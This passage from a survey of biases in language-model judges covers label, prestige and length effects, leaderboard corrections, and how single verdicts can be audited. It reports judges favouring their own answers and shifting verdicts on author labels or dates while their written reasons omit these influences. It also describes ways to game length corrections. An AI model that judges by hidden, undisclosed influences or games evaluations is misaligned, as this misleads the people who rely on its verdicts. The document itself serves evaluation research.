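Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, put labels directly into a pairwise prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all by human writers. The researchers labelled the first text "human" and the second "unknown", for example, and then exchanged the labels without moving the texts, so position bias can't explain a change. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first text won when it had the first of the two labels:

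| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unknown | 18 | | | |
| Human, unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human, language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model, unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With 100 pairs, chance could produce any one of the 3- to 5-point shifts, but not the 16- and 22-point shifts for stories. All 13 shifts also fit the same order of preference: expert, human, language model, unknown. The judges never mentioned the labels in their written reasons. Both models are now old, but all three of Popov's current judges also preferred human names to model names when they scored texts written by models.

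*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories, research papers or products in which the two texts had the same meaning and only the stated publisher differed. Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong and predictable preferences, and those with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were best. Against other venues, models chose a medical paper 96% of the time when it carried the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but chose a computer-vision paper with that name only 19% of the time.

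### Whether reputation is fair evidence

The result for the medical journal points to a serious objection. Reputation contains information, and a judge that can't check every claim may be right to use it. Suppose a judge reads a text and forms an estimate $x$ of its quality, with some error, and also knows that work from source $s$ has average quality $\mu_s$. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the most accurate estimate combines the two:

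$$\hat q = w x + (1 - w)\mu_s, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality within a source and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the judge's error. If $w$ is 0.9 and one university's papers are one point better on average, a rational judge will give the same text 0.1 points more under that university's name. So a small label effect on identical texts doesn't by itself prove prejudice.

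Howell and colleagues reply that prestige carries no information in their experiment, because they change only the name attached to the text. That is true of the experiment, but the judge cannot know that the researchers assigned the names at random. A better test is whether judges use reputation as the formula requires.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that judges act on consistent beliefs about sources. Such a belief should shift judgements of all texts of one kind in the same direction, but most of Sonnet's label effect varies from one text to the next. Khan and colleagues found that judges often react differently when a source's age is given as a founding year rather than as a number of years. Some of their models preferred news outlets with fewer followers, while others preferred those with more. The judges did consistently prefer journals with a higher citation index, which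 is closer to a rational use of reputation.

The associations a judge makes with prestige also have to be accurate. Howell and colleagues had another small OpenAI model write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. In these CVs, authors at famous universities had tenure far more often, although tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. If a judge makes the same associations, its use of prestige will introduce errors even where accurate associations would have helped.

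Whether a judge can legitimately use a source's reputation also depends on the question. Reputation can help a reader decide whether to believe a report whose data nobody can inspect, but it has little place in a judgment of writing quality, where all the evidence is on the page. Using reputation to decide which of two chatbots is better is circular, because the comparison is supposed to show whether they deserve their reputations.

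### Hiding the source

Removing names is the obvious remedy for label effects, since a judge can't react to a label it doesn't see. It is more reliable than telling models to disregard the source, which largely failed when Khan and colleagues tried it. Howell and colleagues add that hiding authors should work better with models than with human reviewers, because software controls exactly what text a model receives, while human reviewers often recognise a colleague's work.

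Evaluators who remove names need to remove them from every answer, because a missing name can itself count against a text. All three of Popov's judges scored the plain filename below the two human names. The "unknown" label came last in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, and Schuster and colleagues' models treated facts without a source as less reliable. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points more often when the paper had no named author, although with 500 such responses that figure is uncertain.

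Removing the name from a text doesn't always hide who wrote it. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini could still tell who had written six of them. The papers were published after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and news coverage had made the work known. The researchers had to change titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. These changes were acceptable because the experiment compared each text only with itself, but in a real evaluation they could affect how good a text seems. A judge is much less likely to have seen a chatbot's new answers in its training data.

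Style is a bigger obstacle for chatbot answers. Popov's judges favoured their own answers under the plain filename, so hiding the source would not remove that preference. Popov also points out that EU law has required AI-generated text to carry a machine-readable mark since 2026, and such a mark is harder to remove than a filename. A separate model could rewrite all the answers in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals, but this can also remove real differences in quality.

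Averaging judges from different companies reduces self-preference without changing the answers. If Sol, Sonnet and Argon score every text with equal weight, their self-preferences add 0.11 points to OpenAI's texts and 0.18 to Google's, and subtract 0.09 from Anthropic's. Google's texts would still score 0.28 points higher than equally good texts by Anthropic, compared with 0.55 if Argon were the only judge. When the answers come from two companies, an evaluator can avoid the problem by using a judge from a third company, if tests show that it doesn't favour either of them.

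Hiding the source is least useful for cited authorities, because a citation is part of the answer. Replacing "the health ministry" with "a source" would remove the credibility an answer gains by naming the ministry, but it would also penalise an answer that cited the ministry correctly. Giving the judge the cited passage is better, because the judge can then check whether it supports the claim.

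## Whether preferring longer answers is an error

The effect of length on a judge is harder to test than the effect of a source label, because making an answer longer or shorter usually changes its content. People often prefer longer answers, so a judge that picks them may be predicting people's preferences accurately.

One position is that judges prefer longer answers because they tend to cover more of the question. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that split a model's win rate into a part unrelated to length and a part that depends on how much information the answers contain. That work attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information.

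The other position is that length is irrelevant, or at least that judges give it too much weight. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers to trivial problems, even when those answers were wrong.

Both positions can be partly true of the same judge. They differ most clearly when an answer gets longer without gaining information. If length only stands in for completeness, the extra words shouldn't change which answer the judge prefers.

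### Padding an answer without adding to it

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language model judges prefer answers padded with repetition. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding new information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, doubling the number of items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

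In ordinary data, longer answers may win because they contain more information, so a correlation between length and verdicts doesn't show that the judge is making an error. In the repeated-list test, the padded answer contains the same information plus a repetition, so preferring it is a mistake. The researchers didn't need human labels to establish this.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. With only 23 answers, the 95% interval for GPT-4's failure rate runs from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a list is also a crude kind of padding, so a judge could pass the test and still favour an answer padded with plausible background and caveats.

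Soumik (2026) tried a subtler version on five newer judges in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Thakur and colleagues. In 50 pairs, a short answer averaging 64 words was paired with a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded to an average of 178 words without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, a full answer of about 485 words was paired with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to completeness should prefer it only in the second.

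All five judges preferred the full answer to the cut one at least 88% of the time, but they differed on the padded pairs. Soumik subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, which gives +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so only the first two are clearly different from zero.

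This is weaker evidence of error than the repeated lists, because elaboration can make an answer easier to follow even when it adds no facts, and nobody asked people which version they preferred.

Soumik also tested a more careful prompt, which had the judges score five criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges then leaned more towards padded answers. For example, the leaning rose from −0.12 to +0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from −0.04 to +0.28 for GPT-4o. These four also agreed with people more often on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 11.5 percentage points. Chance could explain most of the individual changes in leaning. Still, for these judges, a developer who picked the prompt with the higher agreement rate would have picked the one with the stronger preference for padding.

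Questions with known answers give another way to separate the two positions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, could choose the correct one of two solutions to school mathematics problems. The oldest design, DeBERTa, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, was right 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. These differences aren't a matter of taste, since one of the solutions is wrong, but they show that a length bias can favor either longer or shorter answers.

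### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Padding tests can reveal a length bias but don't correct the scores it affects. The best-known correction is in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

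AlpacaEval's creators at first left length uncorrected, because people had shown a similar preference on their data. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making models wordier. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimate it in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the difference in length and the instruction.
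2. Set the length term to zero and leave the other terms unchanged.
3. Average the new predictions over all 805 instructions.

The regression for model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge gap in length counts only a little more than a large one. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values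 allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$ and $\phi_{m,b} = 0.8$. If its answers are one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. Leaving out the instruction term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. At equal length, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appears better than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

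The correction made it much harder to raise a model's score by changing the length of its answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this increase is only moderate (p = 0.07).

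That increase is some of the best evidence that the judge gave length too much weight. Chatbot Arena's ranking at the time reflected its visitors' preference for long answers. If GPT-4 Turbo had given length the same weight as the visitors did, removing the effect of length from its ranking should have made the two rankings less alike.

### When length is part of the quality

The method assumes that evaluators can remove the effect of length without removing any quality. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplification. If a model writes more only when it has more useful things to say, its longer answers will win because of their content. But the regression doesn't measure content, so it will attribute some of those wins to length, and the correction will remove them.

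Even in the corrected scores, the baseline model did about 10 points better when told to be detailed than when told to be concise. That gap could be bias that the regression didn't remove, or the extra detail could have made the answers better.

Developers can also exploit the correction. They could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer is good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then treat the losses as an effect of short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after. A penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

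*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for answers of different lengths. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, and proposes stating the desired length in the instruction so that everyone knows in advance what counts as too long.

### Style control on public leaderboards

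AlpacaEval's correction removes a judge's preference for length, but some leaderboards also remove people's preference for it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for Chatbot Arena. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 20 extra words count for much more when the answers are short.

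Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those of the three formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the features are in standard deviations, the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 56% of the time when the gap in length is one standard deviation. Visitors therefore preferred longer answers, but only modestly. Removing the effects of length and formatting still changed the ranking a lot. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

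LMSYS warns that the method is observational and can't account for something that makes an answer both longer and better, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem. Whether to subtract people's preference for length also depends on what the leaderboard should measure, and someone who wants to know which answers visitors like has no reason to subtract it.

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as extra features in the Bradley–Terry model. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes collected during ordinary conversations. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that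 wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

### Twenty-one correlations close to zero

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. Among their 21 judges, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench pairs ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. They recommend that developers stop treating length as a main concern when they use standard pairwise prompts, though they warn against extending the finding to other prompts and tasks.

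The correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge that ignored length would typically get a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. This doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because judges that give similar verdicts also tend to have similar chance correlations. But if people prefer longer answers on MT-Bench, as they do on Chatbot Arena, a judge that often agrees with them should show some of the same preference rather than a correlation of zero.

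The way the researchers coded the verdicts could matter here. A correlation needs numbers, and Norman and colleagues don't state which numbers they gave to A, B and a tie. Suppose A is +1, B is −1 and a tie is 0. They ran each pair in both orders, so take a judge that always picks the longer answer and a pair in which answer X is 200 words longer than answer Y:

| Order | Length of first minus second | Verdict by position | Verdict as "X won" |
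|---|---|---|---|
| X first | +200 | +1 | +1 |
| Y first | −200 | −1 | +1 |

When verdicts are recorded by position, the verdict and the length difference have the same sign in both rows, so the correlation is strongly positive. Analysts often translate the second verdict back to the original order, as in the last column. If they don't also reverse the length difference, the two rows cancel, and a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a correlation of zero.

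There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would explain why all 21 values are so small. Soumik corrected a related mistake in an earlier version of that analysis, which counted verdicts by position even though the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 padded pairs. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, so other researchers will be able to check.

The measure has another weakness, even if the coding was right. Norman and colleagues credit it to Dubois and colleagues, who instead fitted a regression that limits the influence of very large gaps in length and accounts for which model wrote the answer. A simple correlation does neither, so a few extremely long answers can strongly affect it.

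### How opposite preferences cancel

A pooled correlation would also miss a judge that favours long answers on writing and short ones on coding. For example, a test might have 100 writing pairs and 100 coding pairs. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and the longer answer appears first in half of the pairs. People prefer the longer answer in half of the pairs in each category.

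| Category | Pairs | People choose the longer answer | Judge chooses the longer answer | Correlation of length and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 50 | 75 | +0.5 |
| Coding | 100 | 50 | 25 | −0.5 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The judge must make at least 25 errors in each category. If it makes no others, it agrees with people on 75% of the pairs in both, so neither the overall correlation nor agreement by category reveals the problem. But a model that writes long essays and short programs would win 75% of its comparisons with an equally good model that writes short essays and long programs.

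Soumik found a similar pattern for formatting. Judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headers, bullet points and bold text. GPT-4o's overall preference for markdown was only +0.10, on the same scale as the length results. By topic, it was +0.40 for factual questions, +0.35 for mathematics, −0.15 for coding and −0.45 for creative writing. Each topic had only ten questions, each judged in both orders, so the topic figures are rough.

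Cancellation doesn't convincingly explain all of Norman and colleagues' results, though, because it would require 21 judges to have opposite preferences that balance almost perfectly.

### Other recent measurements

All five of the judges that Soumik tested on padded pairs were also among Norman and colleagues' 21:

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
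|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two studies could both be right if length matters mainly when answers are otherwise equal. Many MT-Bench pairs differ greatly in quality, so a preference about length is less likely to decide the verdict. Even so, a judge with Llama's preference should show a larger correlation than 0.0011 unless something offsets that preference.

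Zarei and colleagues found a much stronger link between length and verdicts when judges compared summaries of science news. When a pair had a winner, it was the longer summary about 74% of the time, although the gap was only 13 or 14 words on average. The correlation between length and verdicts averaged about 0.25 and was clearly positive for all four judges. Two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS 120B, had correlations of 0.0103 and 0.0024 in Norman and colleagues' study.

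The researchers then set each summary's target length at 10% of the article's. A program counted the words, and the model rewrote its summary until it was close enough to the target. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

However, the correlation only fell to about 0.16. One extra word can hardly sway a judge, so the remaining correlation probably comes from something associated with length, such as which model wrote the summary. That could also explain part of the original 74%. Zarei and colleagues also collected no human verdicts, so they can't tell how many of the judges' choices were mistakes.

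To find out how much of a judge's preference for length is error, researchers would need to compare how often people and the judge choose the longer answer in the same pairs, separately for each category and size of length gap. If people chose the longer answer in 58% of such pairs and the judge chose it in 70%, the judge's excess would be 12 percentage points. Researchers would still need pairs in which one answer is padded, because hurried labellers may overvalue length too.

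Soumik made this comparison for formatting, on 30 pairs. On average, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are too few to set a standard, especially since they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, but the same design would work for length.

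## What checking a single decision can show

Measuring a preference for long answers or famous names takes hundreds of verdicts. Someone affected by a judge's decision often has only one, such as an author whose paper scored just below the acceptance threshold. There are four common ways to audit it:

- ask an expert to judge the same case again;
- read the judge's written reasons;
- run the judge again with one attribute changed, such as the stated author;
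- look at the judge's probabilities or stated confidence.

All four can reveal a faulty verdict. They are much worse at showing that a judge is unbiased, because bias mostly changes verdicts when the two answers are close in quality, and a reviewer would then accept either verdict.

### How a biased judge can pass every review

Suppose that the label "expert" multiplies the odds that a judge picks the labelled answer by 2.25 on every pair. The effect on the verdict depends on how close the pair was without the label:

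| Chance of winning without the label | Chance with the label | Extra wins per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 6 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 3 |

The label matters most when the judge is nearly undecided. A reviewer would object only to the extra wins in the top row, where the labelled answer is clearly worse.

In the extreme case, a reviewer could check every decision by a biased judge and find nothing wrong. For example, in 100 pairs of answers from systems X and Y, X's answer might be clearly better in 30 and Y's in another 30, with the other 40 so close that either verdict is defensible. A judge that picks the better answer in every clear pair and X's answer in every close one will choose X 70 times, although the systems are equally good. Someone has to tally the verdicts on the close pairs to see the bias.

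Position bias follows this pattern, since the order of the answers matters most when they are similar in quality. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of Claude-v1, which was close in quality, the verdict stayed the same in both orders on only 67.5% of pairs. That share also varied with the type of question, from 86% on mathematics and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

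### A second opinion from an expert

An expert who judges a pair again, without seeing the judge's verdict, adds one human vote. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and the judge and the expert each err on 10% of pairs, independently of each other. They will disagree on 18% of pairs, and the judge will be wrong in only half of those, so one expert's disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. If two such experts both disagree with the judge, the chance that the judge is wrong rises to 90%.

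These error rates are realistic for people. Two people who each erred on 10% of pairs would agree 82% of the time, about as often as MT-Bench's human labellers did when nobody called a tie. But many pairs don't have a right answer. If qualified people split evenly on a pair, an expert will agree with the judge's verdict half the time, whatever the reason for that verdict.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions gives some information about the overall rate of faults, but less than people tend to expect. If a share $p$ of all decisions is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

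$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A reviewer who finds no faults in 50 decisions still can't rule out a fault rate as high as about 6%, or 600 faults in 10,000 comparisons. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 decisions without a fault. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, the limit for 50 decisions rises to nearly 12%.

The limit is much looser for a subgroup. If a tenth of all pairs have a large gap in length, a sample of 50 contains about five of them, and five clean decisions are compatible with a fault rate as high as 45% among such pairs. The calculation requires a random sample. A reviewer who looks only at decisions that someone complained about may find many faults but can't estimate how common faults are overall.

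### Whether GPT-4 convinced people or corrected them

An expert who sees the judge's reasons before deciding gives a less independent opinion. In the best-known example, from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed labellers GPT-4's explanation when their vote differed from GPT-4's. Labellers could call GPT-4's judgment reasonable but keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%.

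That leaves 41% of cases in which people found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but still preferred their own, so they considered either verdict defensible. GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 34% of votes, counting ties. If the follow-up covered all of these disagreements, a rough estimate is that people shared or accepted more than 91% of GPT-4's verdicts. Checking whether each verdict is reasonable is therefore a lenient test, and it would miss a bias that affected only the verdicts people shared or accepted.

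Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. One of their screenshots supports this. The user had asked for four headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4's judgment included the point that none of one assistant's headlines mentioned ethics, which anyone can confirm by reading them. The labellers earned $20 for 20 two-part questions, at around $35 an hour, so they spent less than two minutes on each. At that speed, they must sometimes have missed points that GPT-4's judgments included.

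But people could also have changed their votes because GPT-4's arguments were persuasive, whether or not they were right. GPT-4 argued fluently for either of the two answers about business etiquette in Japan, depending on which came first, so a labeller could have seen a good argument for either one. Two of the three buttons also began with the word "reasonable". Most importantly, there was no comparison group, because people who had agreed with GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other answer. If a third of them would also have changed their vote, the 34% would mostly measure how persuasive GPT-4 is.

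The experiment in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had the kind of control that this follow-up lacked. In it, 14 model judges assessed proposed answers with or without an explanation. A plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points, and an explanation written to persuade had no greater effect than a plain one. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the added explanation was an empty one that had the same format and gave no support for the answer.

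People may resist persuasion better than these models did, but the experiment shows that a change of mind after reading a good explanation isn't evidence that the explanation was right. The 34% probably includes both corrected oversights and persuasion, and the published figures can't separate them. An auditor can avoid the problem by having experts record their own verdict and reasons before they see the judge's.

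### What review passages reveal about the author's university

Written reasons are useful when they contain claims that a reader can check. They are much less useful for finding out what caused a verdict. The reviews that Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected, in which the same paper carried the name of a higher- or lower-ranked university, show why. Some of the judges commented on the university:

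| Judge | Comment on the author's university | Score | Same paper, other university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" | 6 | 8 (Peking) |
| QwQ 32B | Doesn't recognise Dong A as a top institution, "but that shouldn't bias the review" | 6 | 7 (MIT) |
| QwQ 32B | Savannah State might not be a top institution, "but that shouldn't affect the review" | 7 | 8 (Tsinghua) |
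| QwQ 32B | The same sentence about Savannah State, on another paper | 7 | 6 (ETH Zurich) |

Gemini's comment is the most useful to an auditor because it openly gives an improper reason. An author from Lagos could base a complaint on that sentence without needing a second review for comparison.

The comment about Dong A University shows that QwQ detected the university's name. It doesn't show whether the name affected the score or in which direction, even though it looks like the denial of a bias that QwQ then acted on. QwQ wrote the same sentence about Savannah State in two reviews, and the paper scored lower than its counterpart in one and higher in the other. QwQ's praise is no easier to interpret. In two reviews, it called MIT a good sign and added that it had to focus on the content. It scored the paper a point above the version from a lower-ranked university in one of them and a point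 below in the other.

Even a one-point gap between two versions of a paper isn't clear evidence of a preference for prestige. Another judge, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, gave one paper an 8 under TU Munich's name, calling the university a top-tier institution, and a 7 under the name of a Max Planck Institute, which is also in the higher-ranked group. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate patterns, so the passages don't show how common each pattern is.

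A review can also leave out something that influenced the rating. Gemini never mentioned a higher-ranked university in its reviews, although its final ratings favoured those universities more than almost any other judge's did. Someone reading one of its favourable reviews would find no sign that the university's name had helped.

### How often judges mention what moved them

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured this silence. Six judges compared 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then exchanged the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first text won when it had the newer date, and how often the reasons mentioned the date:

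| Judge | Explanations: shift | Reasons mention date | Stories: shift | Reasons mention date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The verdicts of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories, with no mention of the date in its reasons. A shift that large must have changed verdicts on pairs that weren't close, so a reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing some bad verdicts, though not from the judge's reasons. Labels such as "human" and "unknown" also changed verdicts, and no more than 2% of any judge's reasons mentioned them.

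Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date more often than the other models when judging explanations, but they were about as biased. These mentions still help a reader decide whether the date was a fair consideration. A newer date might be some reason to trust a scientific explanation, but it is little evidence of a story's quality. When judging stories, both models almost never mentioned the date, yet their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points, so a judge that discloses an influence on one kind of question may not disclose it on another.

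All six models are old, and the prompt asked for a concise reason, which left little room for disclosure. But longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined written step-by-step reasoning in seven models on three decision tasks. An automated system proposed factors that might matter, changed them in the inputs, and tested whether the decisions changed more than chance would explain. It took many altered cases to find effects of gender and race in hiring, and of language fluency and formal writing, that the models' reasoning didn't mention.

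*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects to treating every omission as dishonest, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that the model received. A mention isn't proof of influence either, since a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it. This fits QwQ's remarks about universities. Admissions are also hard to count reliably. When one model flagged passages in which another seemed to acknowledge a hint's influence, human annotators judged only 36% of them to be real admissions. The figure was 80% when GPT-4o did the flagging.

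Whether an omission counts as unfaithful matters little when auditing a single verdict. If a judge's stated reasons rarely include an influence that clearly changes its verdicts, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the absence of that influence in the reasons for one verdict.

### When the reasons change but the verdict doesn't

A label can also alter the explanation without altering the choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program that extracts sentences. The judge saw each pair without labels, with true labels, with the labels exchanged, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. The researchers then took the pairs on which the exchanged labels had left the verdict unchanged and measured how far the explanation had moved:

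$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are numerical representations of the explanations written with and without the labels. The distance $\delta$ is 0 if the two representations point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers also checked whether the wording had moved towards the false label, and they found substantial shifts of both kinds. Some movement is harmless, because a model may phrase the same reason differently each time. The distance is therefore most informative when compared with the distance between two explanations written without labels.

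An auditor who swapped the labels and saw the same verdict might conclude that the labels didn't matter, even though they had changed the judge's reasons for it. Someone who uses those reasons to improve a summary could get different advice for the same text, depending on the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge record its evidence before it states a preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source document. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it must score and rank the summaries from them alone. This made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels. It also lets an auditor check whether each cited passage supports the note. A label could still affect which passages the judge cites, so hiding the label is still safer.

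### Asking the same judge again

An auditor can't properly ask a person to judge the same case twice, because the person remembers the first answer. A language model keeps no memory between separate conversations unless the software provides it, so the auditor can repeat the case and change only the author's name. This is the most direct way to test whether the name matters, but one repetition proves very little.

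Suppose that a label raises the chance that the judge chooses answer A from 0.4 to 0.6, which is a large effect. The auditor runs the judge once without the label and once with it. The two verdicts will differ with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$$

A judge that chooses at random would give different verdicts with and without the label 50% of the time, so a changed verdict is hardly more likely from the biased judge than from the random one. The direction of the change helps a little, because in 36% of comparisons the biased judge switches to A when the label appears, while the random judge does so in 25%. The auditor would need about 100 runs with the label and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect on one pair.

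Two runs that give the same verdict don't clear the judge either. In the biased judge's case, this happens 48% of the time.

Real judges are usually steadier than a coin, but not on every pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each on 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the pairs, but differed from its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others.

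Two runs disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. Based on Yagubyan's averages, two runs would disagree on roughly 14% to 21% of pairs. Some of this disagreement may be position bias rather than randomness, because the order of the answers also varied between runs.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict from all 50:

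| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable questions | 15 | more than 50 |

A single run matched the majority decision of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. This figure is a rough guide because it comes from two older models and a small set of questions. It also measures only how consistent a judge's decisions are, and a biased judge can be consistent.

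Running the judges at temperature 0 reduced the noise but didn't remove it. GPT-4o-mini's rate of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining noise to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model.

### Comparing a label with a harmless change

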